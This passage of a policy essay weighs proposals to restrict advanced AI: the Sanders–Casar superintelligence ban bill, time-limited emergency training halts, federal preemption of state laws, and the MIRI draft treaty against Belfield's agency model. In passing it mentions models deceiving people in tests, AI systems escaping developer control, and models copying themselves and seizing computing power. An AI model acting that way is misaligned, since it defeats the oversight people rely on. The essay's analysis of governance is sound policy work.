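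The bill would immediately pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it if a Democratic Congress passed it. The bill is still a useful example because its sponsors had to address questions that a petition can leave open, such as who may change the limit, when it ends and what happens to people who break it.

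### The threshold and who may move it

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold the European Union uses. This is the most precisely defined part of the bill, but the threshold is quite low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations to train. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Read literally, this rule would prevent a company from fixing a security flaw in a model people already use, so the law would need an exception for repairs.

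The secretary who runs the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Some adjustment is necessary. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at the slower rate, a run of about 1.1 × 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^25 today. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could finish it in about a month. At the faster rate, 2.8 × 10^21 operations would be enough, and a single chip could finish in under three months.

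The yearly adjustment could therefore determine whether the law covers a handful of companies or anyone with a good computer. The Standard mentions no cap on the size of the adjustment. If there is none, a secretary could lower the threshold enough to cover university laboratories, or raise it to 10^28 and exempt nearly everyone, without a vote in Congress. Congress could instead let the secretary lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten a year, with published reasons, and reserve larger cuts and all increases for itself. Cambridge took a similar precaution in 1977, when it required a city committee to approve any relaxation of the federal rules on genetic engineering. If the faster estimates are right, though, a factor of ten would not be enough, and Congress would have to act every year.

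### When the pause and the ban would end

According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill's pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The pause has no end date, so the people who control hiring would control how long it lasts. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to weaken the agency first. A Senate that wanted to stop AI could delay confirmations in the same way, turning the pause into a general ban that Congress never passed. A president who wanted AI to go faster could end the pause quickly by rushing hiring and publishing weak rules.

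The moratorium on new data centres in Sanders's earlier bill would have lasted until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That leaves the decision with elected members, but anyone who likes the moratorium can prolong it by blocking the later law. A fixed end date seems better, with an earlier deadline for the department's rules and a recorded vote in both houses on any extension. However, a fixed date can also let a popular law lapse, as happened when the federal ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, although most Americans told pollsters they wanted it renewed.

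The ban on superintelligence would not expire, and Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a new act of Congress could undo it. Under the Senate's present rules, 41 senators could usually block that act even if most voters wanted the ban lifted. But an accidental lapse would be far more serious than with the pause, because a company might use it to build something that nobody could control. Congress could make deadlock less likely by committing itself to a vote without a filibuster, as it has for trade agreements, whenever the department's scientific advisers report that superintelligence can be built safely. The department should not be able to lift the ban by itself.

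### Prison for a vague offence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably meet that definition already, so it might have banned products on sale. By 23 September, the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that exceeds people "across most domains". The release does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each domain, and AI might exceed the average adult years before it exceeds the specialists.

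A system would also count as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it were worse than people at most tasks. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025), was narrower because it counts a system as superintelligence only if it has every characteristic on a list. A company could avoid that definition by building a system that lacks one of them. The Sanders–Casar bill closes that gap and also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. Unless the law sets a minimum level for each characteristic,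 the department could use this clause against almost any advanced model.

Vagueness matters more when the penalty is severe. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be excluded from the AI industry for ten. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside any company. An executive can easily stay below a numerical threshold, but it is much harder to know before training a model whether it will exceed people in most domains. Yudkowsky defended lawful force because people can foresee and avoid it, and this part of the bill meets that standard poorly. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand. A safer draft would reserve prison for people who knowingly exceed the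 threshold or defy an order, and would punish an honest misjudgement of a model's abilities with a fine.

### What the department could do alone

Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could inspect systems and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable them. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors call the most severe penalty for a company the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

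A sensible law would treat these powers differently according to whether a mistake can be undone. A company can reconnect a model to the internet in an afternoon, so officials should be able to order a disconnection immediately and defend it before a judge within days. Nobody can restore a destroyed model or easily reassemble a dissolved company, so a court should have to approve destruction or dissolution first. The model can stay disconnected while the court decides.

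Some court review would apply by default. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has let people harmed by a final agency decision challenge it in court, unless Congress rules this out. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress left "most domains" vague so that scientists could work out the details, judges would ultimately decide what the phrase meant.

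Developers would have little trouble challenging the department's decisions in court, but people who thought it had approved a dangerous model might be unable to sue. American courts usually turn away plaintiffs whose only injury is shared by everybody, and the risk of extinction is that kind of injury. Congress could partly correct this by adding a public advocate to the approval process, with a right to see the test results and demand a second review. State governments might also be able to sue. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government over climate change, partly because the plaintiff was a state.

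The statute could also settle more of the moral question itself. The June 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office includes acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation among the terms the act would define. Congress might define these levels badly, but voters would know who was responsible.

### The critics' case

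Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece that takes the dangers of AI seriously, objects that the bill would give Washington too much power over an important technology. It points to the $9 billion the US Postal Service lost in 2025, but concedes that this does not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its warning about politics is more convincing, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. A commission whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms would be harder to misuse, although recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for presidents to dismiss such commissioners.

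Others oppose any new regulator. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the G20 governments endorsed principles in early September under which countries should avoid creating bodies only for AI and preferably use each sector's existing regulators. A medical regulator can assess a medical chatbot, but this approach works less well for a training run, since a model has no sector until someone decides how to use it.

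Even some AI safety campaigners had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill also has supporters inside the industry, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group and an engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the current course of AI development to end in catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to argue that the bill reflects ignorance of the technology, but it does not resolve the objections to how the bill is drafted.

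### State laws and the power to override them

While Congress has debated, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted their own laws on frontier AI. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations. As under California's law, a developer that complies may train any model.

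These laws are mild compared with the federal bill, yet the industry and the White House have tried repeatedly to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years (Tech Policy Press). The Senate removed it, with 99 senators voting against the moratorium, though they may have had 99 different reasons (Jackson, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That November, congressional Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. They did not publish the provision's text (Institute for Law & AI, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, 2025), and the attempt failed.

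In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though only Congress can override them outright. By spring 2026 the White House wanted a national framework to replace the patchwork of state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn responded with a 291-page draft bill, according to Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026). H.R. 5388 would suspend certain state laws only temporarily, while the federal government prepared a plan (Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025)).

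If California capped training runs, the cap would affect what people in Ohio can use, though they have no say in California's elections. That is a better argument for a national law than companies' usual complaint about the cost of obeying 50 sets of rules. But it also requires Congress to replace the state laws with a rule of its own. The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have moved the decision from state legislatures that had already acted to Congress, which had not.

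Congress could also set a national minimum and let states be stricter. This suits reporting duties and inspections better than a cap on training, because companies can avoid a stricter state's cap by moving the training run to another state. The federal government alone regulates radiation safety at nuclear plants, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new reactors because the state had based it on economic grounds. State limits on data centres might likewise survive a federal AI law if they are based on water and electricity use. Most proposals to override state law exempt "generally applicable" laws, and the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to take years to settle what that phrase covers.

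### The objection that time may run out

All this drafting takes time, and some people argue that a government that waits for a mandate may be unable to act on it by the time it gets one. Barnett makes this argument carefully in a paper published in August 2026. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In the paper, he asks whether governments could still halt it if they later decided to, without assuming that they should halt it now.

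Barnett imagines a regime that forbids training above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This could work because training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few, so once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, officials would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted, either. It would therefore be easiest to act before anyone trains such a model.

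He lists 15 developments that could weaken or destroy this ability and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- further progress in algorithms
- new ways of building AI, or of getting more from a model by running it for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model, whether its developer publishes it or somebody steals it
- the release of models that can obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help

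Barnett thinks governments could undo some of the other ten, though often with difficulty. Smuggled chips scattered around the world are hard to recover. The political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to admit inspectors are easier to reverse.

Growing public support for AI does not belong with the other items on Barnett's list of things that could make restraint infeasible. He has a point if AI companies produced that support with propaganda. But if people used AI for ten years and decided they wanted more of it, their government would no longer have a mandate to restrict it, and there would be nothing undemocratic about that.

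Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would have supported acting in 2023, and will support it again in 2029 if nothing has gone wrong, so it doesn't show that this is the year when a minority may stop waiting. It is a much better argument for measures that are cheap and would be useful whenever the danger came. Barnett recommends several: tracking AI chips, ideally with devices in the chips that report their location; keeping chip production in few places; paying for research on monitoring; and requiring companies to report dangerous abilities and incidents.

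None of these measures halts development, and legislators could adopt most of them without claiming a mandate for a ban. But they have drawbacks. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting computing power, which would strengthen the large companies that the public already thinks have too much influence. The steady progress in algorithms is even harder to control, because governments could slow it only by restricting research. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work to check that they comply. That comes close to violating the core rights in Christiano's account.

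### A halt that ends unless legislators renew it

Preparation would not be enough if a dangerous system appeared next month. The US president could not simply order every company to stop training. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He told Congress that it could overrule him, and Congress did nothing. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

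In March 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt responded to a run on the banks by closing every bank in the country under a 1917 wartime law that hardly fit the situation. Congress met three days later and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day, approving what he had done. Banks began to reopen the following week. This is an encouraging precedent for a halt on AI training, because the government stopped a whole industry within hours and elected legislators took responsibility for the decision a few days later.

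In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been under a declared national emergency since March 1933. Successive presidents had used the emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the banks. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this from happening again, but presidents can renew an emergency every year, and in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority to end one that the president wants to keep. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force when he died in 2024.

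Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. The president may act alone for a week or two. After that the emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it, and each renewal needs a larger majority than the last. In Congress the steps would look like this:

| Stage | Length | Senate votes needed | House votes needed |
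|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | Up to two weeks | None | None |
| First renewal, by majority | Two months | 51 | 218 |
| Second renewal, by 60% | Two months | 60 | 261 |
| Third renewal, by 70% | Two months | 70 | 305 |
| Every later renewal, by 80% | Two months each | 80 | 348 |

Under this rule, Truman's 1952 seizure would have ended within two weeks because Congress took no action. The 2019 border emergency would also have ended, since only 41 senators voted to keep it. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the president's allies could not hide how he was using it.

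Congress could pass a version for AI before any crisis. After a defined event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, the president could halt all training runs above the compute threshold for two weeks. People could keep using existing models, and companies would keep their chips and data and could resume training when the halt lapsed. The president would have to publish the evidence within a few days, and the law would guarantee both houses a vote. Two weeks is little longer than OpenAI's own pause in September 2026, so the first stage would cost the industry relatively little. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a less careful bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Many systems might be capable of such harm without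 being about to cause it, so this power needs a time limit even more than a halt after an escape does.

Ackerman's steps fit terrorism better than AI in one respect. Fear of another attack normally fades over the months, whereas the danger from AI may be just as great after half a year. From about six and a half months, 21 senators could end the halt, and AI companies would know whom to lobby. Ackerman's supporters can answer that six months is enough to pass an ordinary law. The 70 per cent step is harder to reach than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so by that stage an emergency renewal offers no advantage over a law. Still, a rule for AI could reasonably stop at 60 per cent, as South Africa's constitution does for states of emergency. These last 21 days at first, and extending them takes a majority the first time and 60 per cent each time after that.

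### Whether the halt would become permanent

Emergency powers tend to last when they burden people with little influence, such as suspects and immigrants. A training halt would mainly burden some of the richest companies in the world, which would press to end it from the start. There is more reason to worry about the people whom enforcement would affect less visibly. Inspections, chip registers and rules about what researchers may publish could easily outlast the halt, so the law should make them expire when it ends.

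France shows how emergency powers can last even when legislators vote on every extension. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and by the time it ended in 2017, a new law had made some of its powers permanent. Requiring a larger majority for each extension might not have helped. In February 2016 the National Assembly approved an extension by 212 votes to 31, which was 87 per cent of the votes cast but only 37 per cent of the 577 members. A law requiring a majority of all members would have ended the emergency then.

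Governments also avoid strict emergency rules when an easier law is available. During the Covid pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under another statute instead of a state of emergency, which would have needed votes in parliament. A minister then renewed it every month for two years without asking parliament. An emergency law for AI would have to be the only way to order a general halt, or presidents would look for an easier way.

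A design of this kind doesn't help if the president refuses to use it, as Trump probably would. The Standard notes that his executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. Congress could start a halt itself, but it would need two-thirds of both houses to overcome his veto. State legislatures could give their governors a similar short-lived power, and California's would cover several of the most important companies. Congress would remove that option if it overrode state AI laws without passing a limit of its own.

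## How a national mandate extends to other countries

A halt ordered by Congress would stop training runs in the United States but not in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, a company somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. An effective restriction therefore has to cover nearly every country, but American voters can give a mandate only for their own, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people.

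Foreigners have a complaint whether the United States allows AI development or restricts it. People in Nigeria share the risk from a model trained in Texas but have no vote on whether a company may train it. They would also have no vote on an agreement between the United States and China to forbid large training runs everywhere.

### People affected without a vote

On the usual view, states consent for their people. Governments negotiate a treaty, each country ratifies it under its own rules, and a country that stays out has no duties under it. Voters in a democracy keep some control because they choose the people who sign and ratify. But Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each count as one consenting state. And a single country that refuses to join can host a training run that all the others have agreed not to carry out.

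A more demanding answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl discussed this principle in *After the Revolution?* (1970) and found it hard to apply, since nobody can tell who is affected until the options are known. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything. That sounds absurd for most subjects, but it is accurate for a technology that might kill everybody. However, there is no world electoral roll, and several large countries do not hold free elections.

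Some theorists would give a say only to people whom a rule coerces. On this view, Nigerians could demand a say in a worldwide ban on AI development, but not in an American decision to let companies continue it, because that decision coerces nobody in Nigeria. This seems wrong when the decision exposes them to a risk of death.

Thomas Christiano thinks people should have an equal say when they share a common world, in which their stakes are roughly equal. He doubts that the whole planet is one, because people's stakes in global decisions differ so much. He prefers agreements that democratic states negotiate fairly to a world parliament. Extinction is an exception because everyone has a similar stake in avoiding it, but the losses from restricting AI could still be unequal. A country with few doctors, for example, might lose more than Switzerland from a restriction that delayed medical AI.

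A third answer is a global institution that national parliaments can hold to account. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), would require such a body to keep the consent of democratic states, respect basic rights, do better than the feasible alternatives and disclose enough for outsiders to judge it. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal raise a similar concern about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object that people tend to judge AI governance only by its outcomes, and argue that the way decisions are made must also meet a minimum standard of democracy. Even a treaty that prevented a catastrophe could fail this standard, and they find that much of the global governance of AI does fail it.

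The difficulty with this third answer is the long chain between voters and the agency's officials. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends a delegate, who helps supervise the officials. Denmark has shortened the chain for European Union business by requiring ministers to get a negotiating mandate from a parliamentary committee before they go to Brussels. A parliament could likewise require a mandate before its government negotiates changes to an AI treaty's compute threshold.

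None of these answers gives a vote to people who are not yet born. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and embarrass public bodies but cannot overrule them. Such a spokesperson would have trouble knowing what to ask for on AI, because future people would presumably want both to exist and to have better medicines. The best argument on their behalf is that a later generation can lift a ban but cannot undo extinction, although lifting a ban after a century would not undo the harm to people who had lived and died under it. This is a good reason for present voters to be careful, but it gives no authority to anyone who claims to speak for the future.

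### Governments that nobody elected

Under international law, an unelected government can bind its country. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and after he fell, the new government refused to honor his contracts. In 1923 the arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind the state because it had actually governed. The Chinese government's signature on an AI treaty would likewise bind China.

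If China agreed to restrict AI development, the agreement might not morally bind Chinese people, because a government that citizens cannot remove has no mandate from them. A Chinese engineer imprisoned for an illegal training run could complain that she never had a say in the rule, as she could about every other Chinese law. But other countries can accept the Chinese state's promise to stop endangering them without first asking whether its citizens approve. In 1963, the Soviet Union promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and its citizens breathed cleaner air as a result, though they had no say in the promise.

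The promise is harder to defend when keeping it requires new powers over individuals. A cap on large data centres gives a police state few powers it doesn't already have. But Scher and colleagues propose regular interviews with researchers and checks on where they work, which might give such a state a respectable reason to harass people. They concede that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course carries more. Their draft also obliges other countries to offer asylum to people who report violations, but this would help only those who managed to leave.

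### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and published their draft in November 2025. Its parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that safely, the working rules depend on computation:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
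|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with code and data, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models.

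A second rule makes the first enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 operations would take them

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. A run of 10^22 would take 18 days. Somebody could therefore hide a small training run, but not easily a forbidden one, unless they linked many small clusters or found a more efficient method.

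Because methods improve, the draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because consumer computers might otherwise become dangerous, and monitoring those computers would be worse than restricting research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Even so, a national court would be more likely to strike down the research ban than any other part of the treaty.

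Inspectors would use sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers to look for chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a simpler agreement, under which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and governments keep an international body informed of where their chips are. Chips suited to data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores and facilities that destroy them, or briefly in transit. Inspectors under this agreement would try to detect large numbers of undeclared chips, but would not have to account for every chip.

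The MIRI draft is weak on inspections of the two leading powers. The treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve a surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The American and Chinese intelligence services would still watch each other, and each country's inspectors would be present at approved training runs, but surprise inspections matter most for secret projects.

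### Whether two powers may impose it on the rest

The council could impose a good deal on other countries without asking them. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official. The two governments could amend the treaty for all its members, while the other members could only recommend amendments, not vote on them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an amendment needs a majority of the parties and binds only those that ratify it. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A Brazilian government elected on a promise to withdraw would therefore have to give up the technology its voters wanted to use.

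Taiwan's position is even stranger, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept that it is a country. The draft would have Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles without being a member. Taiwan already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified before it lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971. Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, would then follow rules written partly by China, which claims it as Chinese territory.

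Countries that never joined could not buy AI chips. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a dangerous project, the draft would allow cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The force must be necessary and proportionate, must not be used to take territory, and must stop when the danger has passed. Yudkowsky defends lawful force on the grounds that people can foresee and avoid it, and this argument applies fairly well to a published numerical limit. But the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a weather model slightly above the limit could in theory become a target, even though most informed people would think the model harmless.

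The usual justification for restricting AI development in other countries is self-defence, which does not require the attacker's consent. If a country were about to release something that would kill everyone, others would be justified in stopping it even if it had never signed an agreement. But it is hard to know when that is true. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite later attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Those attacks show that states do such things, but they do not establish a right to do them.

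The draft also lets any single member use force without prior approval, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. This invites the unilateralist's curse, because an attack could happen if just one member mistook a harmless data centre for a dangerous one. Requiring several members to agree beforehand, including some without an AI industry, would greatly reduce that danger. This would slow the response somewhat, but a large training run takes months.

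### The fear of a permanent hierarchy

Even a peaceful agreement might entrench the current international order. One signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence fears that the United States and China would build the technology and forbid other countries from doing the same, while offering limited aid to those that cooperated. Such a monopoly would go further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricted nuclear weapons, because it would restrict other countries' means of invention, perhaps permanently.

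The signatory accepts that a superintelligence nobody could control would serve neither country, but worries about what happens if the builders do manage to control it. A treaty like the MIRI draft would stop the two leaders as well as their followers, but the leaders would keep the most chips, the best existing models and the power to decide when the ban ends. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, a worse hierarchy than any they propose. They are probably right, though the comparison does not explain why the council should start with two members rather than ten.

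The nuclear precedent gives the followers reason for suspicion. In 1968 the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads. American policy on computing does not reassure them either. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

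But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers a partial remedy. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The MIRI draft has no time limit from the start. If an AI treaty needed renewal by a majority of its members, they could use their votes to bargain for benefits, such as a share in those of the models that remain legal. The treaty might also lapse at a bad moment, so the members would have to vote well before the deadline.

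### An agency on the nuclear model

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a less drastic arrangement in which countries would first regulate their own frontier AI companies, with risk assessments before large training runs and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then check that each country's regulation worked. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

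The two plans rest on different ideas of the danger. Belfield would let companies train very large models once a regulator was satisfied, while Scher and colleagues think no regulator knows how to tell whether such a model is safe. If they are right, an agency that certified training runs would give false assurance; otherwise, the world would give up a great deal for nothing under their treaty. The disagreement is partly technical, and legislators would benefit from hearing both sides before choosing which kind of treaty to seek.

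Belfield's plan does better on legitimacy. A country that declined to join would lose access to some chips, which is a heavy penalty but leaves it a real choice. The IAEA has a board of 35 countries, many of them without nuclear weapons, and a conference in which every member has a vote. Its AI counterpart would also promote research and share the benefits. Combining promotion with supervision worked badly at the US Atomic Energy Commission, but poorer countries are unlikely to accept inspectors from an agency that offers them nothing in return.

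The incentive depends on how concentrated chip production stays. Belfield notes that between one and three companies control many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment. China is trying to end its dependence on these companies. It has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States still lets it buy, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chips are many years behind. An agreement that relies on the threat of withholding chips would therefore weaken each year. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build, with agreements between adversaries coming near the end.

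### From protest to a treaty

Public pressure has helped produce arms control before. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest.

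The superpowers had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave their leaders a more personal interest in reaching one. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Letters to Congress were heavily against it at first. President John F. Kennedy campaigned for it with a citizens' committee, and by September about four in five Americans supported it in polls. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds.

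Campaigners had wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed them underground. To win over the armed forces, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty removed the harm from fallout, which parents could measure in their children's teeth, and the movement shrank. An AI agreement could have a similar effect. If governments stopped agents from breaking into other people's computers, voters might lose interest while companies went on building more capable models.

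The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, as the defence researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed in 1980. In November 1982 nine states voted on a freeze. Eight approved it, California with only 52 per cent of the vote, and Arizona rejected it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but that October the Senate voted down a similar measure, 58 to 40. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

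Three years later Reagan signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Lawrence Wittner gives it a large share. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 with his own economic reasons to end the arms race. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that protest pushed American governments to begin negotiations. This fits the dates, since Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in June 1982, the month about a million people marched in New York. Knopf's claim leaves open whether the talks would have achieved anything with a different Soviet leader.

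In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests despite public support for it. Bill Clinton had signed the treaty, and a poll commissioned by its supporters that summer found 82 per cent of Americans in favour. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the number required. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests or that the arsenal would stay reliable without testing. Few senators feared losing their seats over the vote. The United States nevertheless continued the voluntary halt to testing it had begun in 1992.

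An AI treaty would have to clear the same two-thirds vote in the Senate. If every senator votes, 34 can defeat a treaty, and the 34 from the least populous states represent about 7 per cent of the population. Those senators are very unlikely to all vote together, but the figure shows that ratification follows public opinion only loosely. Congress can also approve an arms agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on Soviet and American missiles. Either way, Congress would need to pass a statute to punish companies that broke the agreement, and a later president could probably withdraw without anyone's approval. A government negotiating with the United States would therefore want to know whether both major American parties supported the agreement.

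### Whether a treaty can come out of a race

Many people who would like a treaty think the leading governments have already chosen to race, and that no agreement is possible until they stop. A rough calculation shows why they may be right. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and a halt by both sides at 50, and counts either defeat or catastrophe as 0. If its chance of winning is q, and the chance that the winner loses control of its system is d, then racing is worth

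100 × q × (1 − d).

A government that gives itself an even chance of winning the race should prefer a halt if it thinks there is any danger at all. If it puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, it should race unless it thinks the danger is above 37.5 per cent. The country that believes it is ahead, at present the United States, is therefore harder to persuade.

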